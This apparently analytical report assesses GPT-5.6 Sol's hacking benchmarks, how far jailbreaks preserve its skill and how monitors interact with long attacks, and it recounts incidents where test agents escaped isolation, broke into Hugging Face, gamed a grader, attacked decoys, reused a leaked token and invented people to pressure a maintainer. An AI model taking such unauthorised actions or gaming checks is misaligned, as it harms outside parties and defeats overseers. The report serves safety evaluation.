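| SEC-Bench Pro | Find a flaw and trigger it | 183 flaws | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw into control, with partial credit | 41 flaws | 73.5% | 47.9% |
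| ExploitGym, two hours | Turn a known flaw into a complete exploit | 869 challenges | 24.9% | 15.1% |

### Puzzles and simple web flaws

OpenAI chose its 63 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles because GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. Each model tested gets a Linux machine with common hacking tools. Sol scored 96.7%, which leaves about two puzzles unsolved, and even Luna scored 85.2%. All three models passed OpenAI's threshold for High on this test, but scores this high leave almost no room to measure improvement in later models. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

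The CVE-Bench test is closer to a real attack. The paper that introduced it, *CVE-Bench* (2025), describes 40 flaws in real web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. OpenAI used only 34 of them because of technical problems with the rest. The model had to probe each application from outside, without a description of the flaw or the source code. OpenAI averaged the success rate over three attempts instead of counting the best one, partly because an attacker who succeeds consistently is harder to detect. OpenAI's own security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward.

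Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026) as showing Sol's score on CVE-Bench quickly reaching 80% and then passing 90%. That is hardly an advance, since *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the same version of the test, 1.0. That version also had scoring faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied its checklist to CVE-Bench and reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. Sol's score may therefore be somewhat too high.

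### Finding flaws in browser engines

SEC-Bench Pro tests the first stage on much harder software. OpenAI used 183 flaws from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The model has to study an old, vulnerable version of the engine and write an input that triggers the flaw. It gets the relevant parts of the source code, the broad type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not the original report or the fix.

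An answer counts only if it triggers the expected flaw in the vulnerable version. The graders also run it on a repaired version and on the latest one to rule out unrelated crashes. Another AI model then judges the evidence. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this judge had 99.1% precision, meaning very few of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Sol solved 71.2%, or about 130 of the 183, and its "ultra" setting raised that to 74.3%. These are strong results on software that security researchers have studied for years. But people had already found and fixed every flaw in the set, so the test measures rediscovery, and Sol may have seen some of the fixes in training. The same kind of search can also turn up new flaws. While building and running the benchmark, Lee and colleagues found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

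### Turning known flaws into control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers all three stages for 41 known flaws in V8. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. The benchmark divides progress into 16 steps: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for partial control inside the engine's sandbox, five for control outside it, and two for taking over the program.

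OpenAI's score is the average share of the 16 steps that the model achieved, combined over five attempts at each flaw. A model that only triggered every flaw would score 31%, and one that did everything except take over the program would score 88%. Sol could therefore, in principle, have scored 73.5% without completing a single exploit.

Sol probably did better than that. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 did so with one at most. In OpenAI's launch figures, Mythos Preview scores 74.2%, almost the same as Sol, so Sol may have completed a similar number of exploits. But two models can reach the same average in different ways, and a count of Sol's complete exploits would settle this. The test also runs the V8 engine by itself, whereas an attacker who took over V8 in a real browser would still face the browser's other defences.

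ExploitGym's 869 challenges cover 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each challenge, the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to build an exploit that retrieves a hidden string, with no credit for partial progress. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the challenges (about 216) within two hours and 33.7% (about 293) within six hours. The two-hour result is about two-thirds higher than GPT-5.5's 15.1%, though OpenAI says it "almost doubles" that score. The summary table in the launch announcement lists Sol's six-hour score next to GPT-5.5's 15.1%, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

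Results depend heavily on whether the software's standard defences are on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) ran its main tests on 898 challenges with those defences off. GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Mythos Preview solved 157. *ExploitGym* then repeated each model's solved challenges with the defences on, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 and Mythos Preview 45. OpenAI does not state which setting it used for Sol. If the defences were off and Sol's successes fell in the same proportion as GPT-5.5's, its 216 successes would drop to about 38, or 4% of the challenges.

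The scoring rule has the opposite effect because it excludes exploits that would be just as useful to an attacker. GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden string in 210 challenges, but 90 of those counted as failures because it used a different flaw from the intended one.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on. The filters blocked every attempt, but the researchers used standard prompts and didn't try a jailbreak.

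### How much the scores depend on the set-up

OpenAI's results are probably lower bounds. Sol's ExploitGym score rose by almost nine percentage points when it had four more hours. Mythos Preview was still solving new challenges when Wang and colleagues ended its six-hour runs.

The scores for GPT-5.5 have changed even more. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported in June that GPT-5.5 had scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI gave 15.1% and 45.8% for what it called the same model. Different time limits or test versions may explain the difference. If the June figure for SEC-Bench Pro is the fairer comparison, Sol's lead on that test falls from 25 points to eight.

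GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for vetted defenders, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, higher than Sol's six-hour result. It might be better at writing exploits, or have had an easier set-up.

### VulnLMP: several days against hardened software

VulnLMP is OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test and the only one it lists for the Critical threshold. The targets are real, widely used and hardened programs, including browsers, and the model can read their source code. The test has no known answer. The model has to decide where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a promising flaw into something an attacker could use. OpenAI's supporting software lets the model follow many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods.

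OpenAI set a high standard of proof, under which a crash counts only as a lead. For more credit, the model needs reproducible results and proof of harm or control, shown through a channel run by the grading system. These requirements guard against crediting overstated findings or the many crashes that have no security significance.

Sol sustained research campaigns for several days. It wrote inputs that triggered real faults, cut each input down to the part that triggered the fault, and explained the cause. Its best runs found credible memory flaws in hardened targets. In some cases Sol gained partial control, which let it extract data, alter it or disrupt the order in which the program ran its instructions. Sol was also more efficient than GPT-5.5 at picking leads and abandoning dead ends, and it gained partial control through one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to cause a crash.

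Sol did not produce a complete exploit. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor judgement in exploit development, rather than to a lack of breadth in its search. Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved a long effort, turning crashes into control of a program, and recognising flaws that could only crash it. Poor judgement matters because a single exploit can take days of work, and a model that can't tell which of 50 crashes matters will spend most of its effort on the wrong ones.

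People might supply some of that judgement. OpenAI says Sol worked within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but doesn't say how much of the supervising and redirecting humans did. An experienced attacker could presumably pick out the best of the same leads. VulnLMP is therefore better evidence of what Sol can do alone than of what an expert could do with it.

*Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a test by the security company ZeroPath. Models had to find an unknown flaw in software that much of the internet depends on, such as Firefox and the web server nginx, and use it to run code on the target. The targets also included versions from 2010 and 2015, which ZeroPath expected to be easier. GPT-5.6 failed in all 19 runs, though it submitted a supposed exploit in seven of them. Claude Opus 5 also failed in all 19 and refused the task in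 ten. Nineteen failures do not rule out occasional success, because a model that succeeded 15% of the time would still fail 19 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Why OpenAI rated Sol below Critical

Sol would have been rated Critical if it had produced zero-day exploits across many hardened systems, but OpenAI reports that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the tested software in standard configurations. OpenAI treats VulnLMP as evidence that Sol is High but not Critical.

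Given the published facts, this is a reasonable reading of the rule, because a model that cannot complete one such exploit in several days of resource-intensive searching is unlikely to produce them across many systems. But the conclusion rests on a failure to find something, and OpenAI does not report the number of targets, runs or leads, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was. The narrow wording also does not rule out less severe exploits, or exploits that work only in unusual configurations.

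VulnLMP is mostly about flaws in individual programs, so it is little help in judging whether Sol could carry out a complete novel attack, which would also count as Critical. Irregular's tests and AISI's simulated networks are more relevant, and Sol still did not reliably finish long attacks in them.

GPT-5.5 had received the same rating. MindFort, a security company, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) as reporting no complete exploit on VulnLMP and the same weakness in judgement. Sol got further than GPT-5.5 but received the same rating, so the rating gives little indication of how close a model is to the threshold. Mowshowitz got the impression from OpenAI's description that Sol had come reasonably close. The breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, has since led to a dispute about the rating.

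### Irregular's tests on current systems

Irregular, the outside security firm, saw Sol complete attacks using unknown flaws. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses phones, databases and other products as people run them, with their normal defences. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a fixed starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance.

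| Predicted difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 3 of 69 (4%) |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 (10%) | 11 of 205 (5%) |

(OpenAI rounds some of these percentages down, so its figures are up to a point lower.)

Even a 10% success rate is worrying, because each success is an attack on a product that people currently use. Sol did about as well on the medium challenges as on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty predictions are rough.

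One of the new zero-days let read-only users change and delete data in a widely used database system, and another let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw. Irregular reported all the flaws to the parties responsible.

Sol's speed may matter as much as its skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a flaw that developers had just fixed in their public code. Sol had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared there, while the fix took four days to reach users in a release.

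Sol's results were closer to GPT-5.5's on Irregular's other two suites. Sol solved seven of the 11 long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. Its average success rate was 28%, about three points higher than GPT-5.5's. Both models solved all 22 medium and hard Atomic challenges, which are short tasks with a single goal. Sol averaged 98% on network attacks, 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 56% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.5 was within two points on each.

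### Why Irregular saw a smaller gain than AISI

Irregular judged Sol on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. AISI saw a clearer improvement, with Sol completing The Last Ones seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. A moderate improvement would fit both sets of results. Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber was almost double GPT-5.5's, but chance could explain that gap (p ≈ 0.13) and some of the gap AISI found.

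Irregular based its cautious verdict on more than the success rate. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws, and each success with Sol cost about the same or slightly more. By those standards, Sol gives an attacker more of the same capability that GPT-5.5 already offered.

The tests also measure different abilities. Persistence helps a lot on AISI's undefended network, where a route is certain to exist, but FrontierCyber has real defences and no guaranteed route. Persistence can't fully explain the difference in results, because CyScenarioBench also consists of long attacks and Sol gained only three points there. Irregular found that Sol did worse when a task needed quick decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period.

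Both models can now solve every medium and hard Atomic challenge, so these challenges can measure little further improvement. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored close to zero on the hardest of them until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn.

Internet access may also have affected the results. OpenAI describes AISI range tests in which models could go online to fetch their own tools, while Irregular intended its CTF-style tests to be offline. It is unclear whether these internet settings applied to all the runs behind the published scores. Running both models on both firms' tests, with the same time and internet access, would show how much these conditions matter.

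### Is Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them?

OpenAI uses this claim to argue that broad access to the model currently helps defenders more than attackers, but it words the claim in two ways. In the system card's introduction, it says Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". Elsewhere, it says Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", a version that is much easier to support.

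VulnLMP, FrontierCyber and CatastropheBench all support the narrower form, but it is nearly true by definition. An attack that starts from an unknown flaw includes finding the flaw, so no attacker can complete such attacks more often than it finds flaws. The more useful question is how large the gap between those two rates is.

Sol scored 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and 24.9% on ExploitGym, but these scores are not directly comparable because the tests use different flaws and give the model different help, and some of the ExploitGym flaws may be impossible to exploit. VulnLMP is better evidence because Sol tried both to find and to exploit flaws in the same targets. It produced several credible leads but no complete exploit. ZeroPath describes a similar pattern outside these tests. It cites a Mozilla report that one AI model found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, but notes the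 lack of clear cases in which AI alone took an attack on important software from discovery to use.

On weakly defended software, the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them nearly disappears. Sol does both for most of the flaws in CVE-Bench. OpenAI describes the recent gains in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "broad but shallow", meaning that the models can look for flaws and develop exploits over long periods, potentially at scale, against unhardened targets. Sol's failures against browsers are therefore little evidence that such targets are safe.

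There is less evidence on whether Sol can fix flaws. None of the cyber capability tests in the system card measures this. Sol is a strong programmer, so it can probably write many repairs, but a good repair must also close the flaw completely without breaking anything else. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* says OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme is aimed at 30 or more open-source projects. OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.5-Cyber, before Sol's release, so it isn't a test of Sol.

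Even if the claim is right about the model, defenders may not have the advantage. They have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to everyone who uses the software, while an attacker needs only one system that is still exposed. Wang and colleagues point out that sophisticated attackers could finish exploits that a model has only partly built. A jailbroken model that produces good leads would be valuable to them even if it never completed an exploit by itself.

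OpenAI warned in July that the defenders' opportunity might narrow as models got better at attacking. By early September it had rated Astra Critical.

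## Does a jailbroken model keep its hacking skill?

GPT-5.6 Sol probably keeps most of its hacking skill when jailbroken. OpenAI found that a jailbreak from its own automated search lowered Sol's score on a set of long hacking tasks by less than one percentage point. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve Sol's skill, but OpenAI gives no figures for them. Neither organisation has published jailbroken Sol's scores on AISI's simulated networks.

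### Why a jailbreak can make a model worse

A jailbroken model may answer but make more mistakes in the hacking task because the jailbreak prompt is long and convoluted. It may also cooperate for the first 20 steps of an attack and refuse at the 21st, leaving the break-in unfinished.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaking and gave it that name. They needed questions whose answers they could check, which ruled out most harmful requests, since it takes an expert to judge whether a bomb design would work. So they made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers. In another test, they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse.

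The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and the jailbroken model gets 60%, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals wouldn't count as mistakes. Some jailbreaks had almost no tax, while others that prevented refusals about equally well had a tax of up to 92% on maths.

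Those models were much weaker than Sol. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, five sets of biology questions and several Claude models. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% at its highest effort setting. Weaker models often couldn't understand the instructions in complicated jailbreaks.

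The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Opus 4.6 lost very little on questions that mostly tested recall, but its average score on a set of DNA cloning problems fell from 97% to 73%. Hacking also takes a lot of reasoning, so a jailbroken model may lose some of its hacking skill.

Zhu and colleagues also tried nine of the jailbreaks on 30 long biology tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 used tools and delegated work to copies of itself. The average loss was 40%, far more than on the question sets. They call this result preliminary, partly because they adapted the jailbreaks to long tasks in only one fairly simple way, and a determined attacker might do better.

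The average also matters less than the best case, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. One of the nine lowered the model's score by less than 2%, and another lowered it by 76%. The least damaging jailbreak is useful only if it also gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current ones. AISI's automated attack from February got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score on the biology questions by only about 2% at the highest effort setting. The attack did much worse on the long tasks, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to it interfering with the task instructions.

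They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that it is safe to release. They also recommend testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. OpenAI has published one such test for Sol and hacking.

### OpenAI's CyberGym experiment

OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, about the same as running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for a month. In its launch announcement, OpenAI calls the searches "black-box", which normally means the attacker sees only a system's inputs and outputs.

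OpenAI then tested the best universal jailbreak from the search on CyberGym. In the benchmark's main task, a model receives a description of a known software flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The attacker's score is the share of tasks that Sol solves. OpenAI says an attempt can involve hundreds of tool calls (actions such as running a command). CyberGym is therefore a much better test of hacking than a set of exam questions.

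| Jailbreak | Blocking | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Presumably off | 83.6% | Sol's normal skill on these tasks |
| Best one from the search | Off | 83.0% | The skill Sol has left when jailbroken |
| The same one | On, before further repairs | 10.0% | What an attacker could have got through the early safeguards |
| The same one | On, after further repairs | 0% | What the attacker could get with that jailbreak afterwards |

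The top two scores show that Sol kept about 99% of its score (83.0 / 83.6), a jailbreak tax of 0.7%. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the true gap could be somewhat larger. OpenAI doesn't give a margin of error or the number of tasks. If there were 500 tasks and the two runs were independent, the gap would have a margin of about 4.7 points either way, and the true tax could be as high as 6%, which would still be a small loss.

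OpenAI ran its capability tests with reduced safeguards, but it doesn't say whether the version of Sol that scored 83.6% still refused some tasks. If Sol did refuse some, its real skill is higher than that score, and the jailbreak reduced its performance a little more than it seems to have.

OpenAI got the 83.0% score by letting the attack run with nothing blocking it, so it is not the failure rate of the product that people use. With blocking on, the scores were 10.0% and 0%. The 10.0% comes from an early internal campaign, before OpenAI had finished the safeguards, but it was still a serious result at the time because an attacker may need to solve only one task.

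The 0% figure covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already had while it made the repairs. The repairs may also have helped against other jailbreaks, because OpenAI says the attack informed its plans for strengthening the whole system, but both OpenAI and AISI expect more jailbreaks to be found.

OpenAI doesn't say what the repairs behind the 0% result detect. If they detect that particular jailbreak, a modified version might get through. If they detect the hacking itself, they should stop many other jailbreaks too, but they would probably also block more legitimate security work. Testing the repaired system against new jailbreaks would show which is the case, and the result would be more informative than the 0%.

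OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's newer model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also retests old jailbreaks to check that its fixes still work. In a separate safety overview, it describes Astra as more robust than Sol "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer tasks. Refusal rates don't measure how good a model's answers are when a jailbreak succeeds.

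### Why one reusable jailbreak matters so much

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an attack that needs a new trick at every step will usually fail. In the earlier example of a 100-step attack, where each step needs its own trick and each trick works 95% of the time, the attacker finishes only 0.6% of the time.

That figure assumes that the tricks succeed or fail independently. They probably wouldn't, because a trick that works on one request for help with an exploit will often work on the next. If all 100 steps succeeded or failed together, the attacker would finish 95% of the time. A universal jailbreak moves the attacker closer to that extreme, because one method works for the whole task.

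AISI seems to include this in its meaning of a "universal" jailbreak. Davies, who has led AISI's work with developers on jailbreaks, uses the term for jailbreaks that let a user carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model.

Even a universal jailbreak has to get past the monitors at every step, though, which helps the defender. In OpenAI's figures, the jailbroken model's score fell from 83% to 10% with the early safeguards on, so about 12% of the attempts that should have succeeded still did. If a typical attempt took 200 tool calls and the monitors had the same independent chance of catching each one, a chance of only about 1% per call would be enough to produce that drop.

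Real monitors probably block messages less evenly than that. They might stop some tasks at once and miss others completely. Still, a monitor that looks weak on single messages can be quite effective against a long attack if one block ends the attempt.

### Reading AISI's scores as what a jailbreaker could get

AISI's capability scores for Sol are a reasonable rough estimate of what someone with a good universal jailbreak could get from the model, but nobody has published a measurement of this. AISI tests skill and safeguards separately. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a December study that also included Sol, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect performance with them on. The study used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and its announcement names only the two Astra models as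 having solved it.

The estimate is most reliable for short tasks. Sol scored 95% on AISI's expert puzzles, and even a 5% jailbreak tax would still leave it at about 90%. CyberGym also consists of separate tasks, so the near-zero tax OpenAI measured on it is fairly direct evidence for short tasks, at least for jailbreaks as good as the one OpenAI tested.

Long attacks are harder to judge, because small losses add up. Sol completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. Suppose a jailbreak made Sol slightly less likely to succeed at each step, and a failed step ended the attack:

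| Loss at each step | Completion rate over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 0.7% (the CyberGym tax) | 56% |
| 2% (AISI's automated attack on Opus 4.6) | 37% |
| 7.7% (average of 28 jailbreaks on Opus 4.6) | 5% |

These figures almost certainly overstate the attacker's losses, because they were measured on whole tasks or questions, and a model on a cyber range can often retry a failed step. But they show why "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" is hard to interpret without numbers. AISI might have seen a drop of one or two points on a public benchmark and reasonably called it negligible, even if the same jailbreak substantially reduced Sol's success rate on a long range.

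OpenAI measured how much capability Sol lost under the jailbreak it had chosen as its best, and AISI's jailbreaks may work quite differently. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful output, and that there is no agreed way to describe how severe one is. AISI's were clearly towards the severe end, since some of them worked on long hacking tasks. They plausibly also preserved skill, given what Zhu and colleagues found for strong models and what OpenAI found for Sol.

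The inference is weakest for research that takes several days, such as OpenAI's VulnLMP test. A jailbreak would have to last far longer than on CyberGym, and the account's activity would be the kind of large-scale vulnerability research that OpenAI's monitors look for. There is no public evidence on whether any jailbreak of Sol can last that long.

AISI could settle much of this by running The Last Ones under two conditions, one with safeguards off and one with a jailbreak against the full set of safeguards. A third condition, with the jailbreak but with blocking off, would separate lost skill from blocked attempts. Ten attempts per condition would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, AISI would need about 93 attempts per condition. At the roughly $85 per attempt that AISI paid with Claude Opus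 4.6, all three conditions would cost about $24,000. AISI could publish the completion rates without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

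## What did the model do to real systems when safeguards were off?

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, though a different, unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of it. Later that month, Sol took two unauthorised actions on the public internet during a test by AISI. An OpenAI model that the company has not named also broke into a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular.

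All three cases began as hacking tests in which the testers had deliberately reduced the cyber safeguards, and the models then went beyond their assigned targets. None was a jailbreak or a user's misuse of the product, but they show what a model can do to real systems when cyber safeguards do not stop it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests exploit building, with tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that use tools and work on their own). The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers that guard the public product. They also ran without that product's standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions.

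On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a software service inside OpenAI's research network. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

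The Hugging Face intrusion goes further than AISI's range results, in which Sol started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The agents found their own way into Hugging Face, and no human told them to go there. Hugging Face also had real defenders, who eventually detected and stopped the intrusion.

But someone with one jailbroken account could not simply repeat the attack. OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the agents could pool their work.

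### What can be credited to Sol?

OpenAI says the other model "primarily" drove the incident. OpenAI first called this model "even more capable" than Sol, and later described it as comparable in scale and trained to be highly persistent. These descriptions can both be true, because models of similar size can differ a lot in capability. OpenAI used the model only for internal research and never meant to release it.

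OpenAI also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and 5% on Sol. Since the attack involved roughly 700 agents, about 35 would have run on Sol. This share depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that Sol was less likely to join in.

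| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Carried out the main chain of attacks | Reproduced an exploit that another agent had already worked out |
| Furthest access | Administrator-level access across several groups of machines | Code running on one production server, with wider access denied |
| Private material | Code repositories, archives and many credentials | A small number of rows from private datasets, some of which it copied to a public one |

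Sol should therefore not get credit for the main compromise, the administrator access or most of the stolen material. The internal model achieved these things through a group of agents. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

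Sol got a working exploit to run on a company's live server by itself. This is serious even though Sol used other agents' discoveries, because human attackers share their discoveries too. The incident is better evidence that Sol can use a known method against a real target than that it can invent one.

These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to analyse much of the material, which was more than they could read in six days at OpenAI. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

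### Why the agents attacked, and a problem with the test scores

The agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They were worried that the grader would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

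Impossible tasks seem to have pushed them towards this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The attack brought the agents no benefit, because OpenAI's grader did not check how they had got their answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI also used this grader for the ExploitGym score of 24.9% it published for Sol at launch. The benchmark's designers reject exploits of any flaw except the intended one. If OpenAI used its looser grader, Sol's score could include exploits of other flaws, or even answers it got by cheating.

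OpenAI later built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets placed outside the assignment. In September, it reported that without production safeguards, Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests, while the newer model Astra never did. The figure measures attempts, not successful break-ins, and comes from tasks chosen because they were likely to prompt cheating. Still, it suggests that Sol's small share of the Hugging Face attack was not due to restraint.

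### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the agents got in. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings of the company's investigation.

Signs had appeared as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the same internal service to communicate, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked that service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the managers in charge of the response did not understand the message board's significance.

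Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started a separate investigation. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI's first announcement left out most of this sequence and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

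OpenAI did not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors for these behaviours after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the public product's instructions and supporting software. This is more reassuring about a model that strays by itself than about a criminal, who would ask for the attack and try to override those instructions. The classifiers are more relevant there. OpenAI says they would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but AISI's jailbreaks got past Sol's classifiers on some long hacking tasks.

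### AISI's incident

On 4 August, AISI disclosed an incident from its own hacking exercise, which it had run 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access so they could fetch tools. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The models did not escape from a sandbox, and AISI found no resulting harm.

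Sol took both actions in a single run. In the first, according to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the second, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Sol needed neither action to achieve its goal, which was to get into the simulated network and retrieve the hidden string.

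Mythos 5 went much further. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs (3%) and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 (21%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p ≈ 0.02) if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and Sol's first action depended on a leftover token. Sol may well be less inclined than Mythos 5 to misbehave, but one exercise isn't enough to establish that.

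AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

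These attempts had limited effects, so they are weaker evidence of hacking ability than the Hugging Face breach. But they show that Sol also acted without authorisation outside OpenAI's test environment.

### Irregular's incident

OpenAI disclosed the Irregular case on the same day. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional company they were supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and found and used credentials there.

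OpenAI does not name the model in this case. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists Sol among the models in Irregular's tests and cites the companies' disclosures, but OpenAI's disclosure names Sol only in connection with AISI. The case therefore can't count as evidence about Sol. Even if the model was Sol, the case would add little, because the flaw was basic and Sol had already done well on simple web flaws in CVE-Bench.

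Accounts of the cause also differ slightly. A source told Axios that the tests included internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

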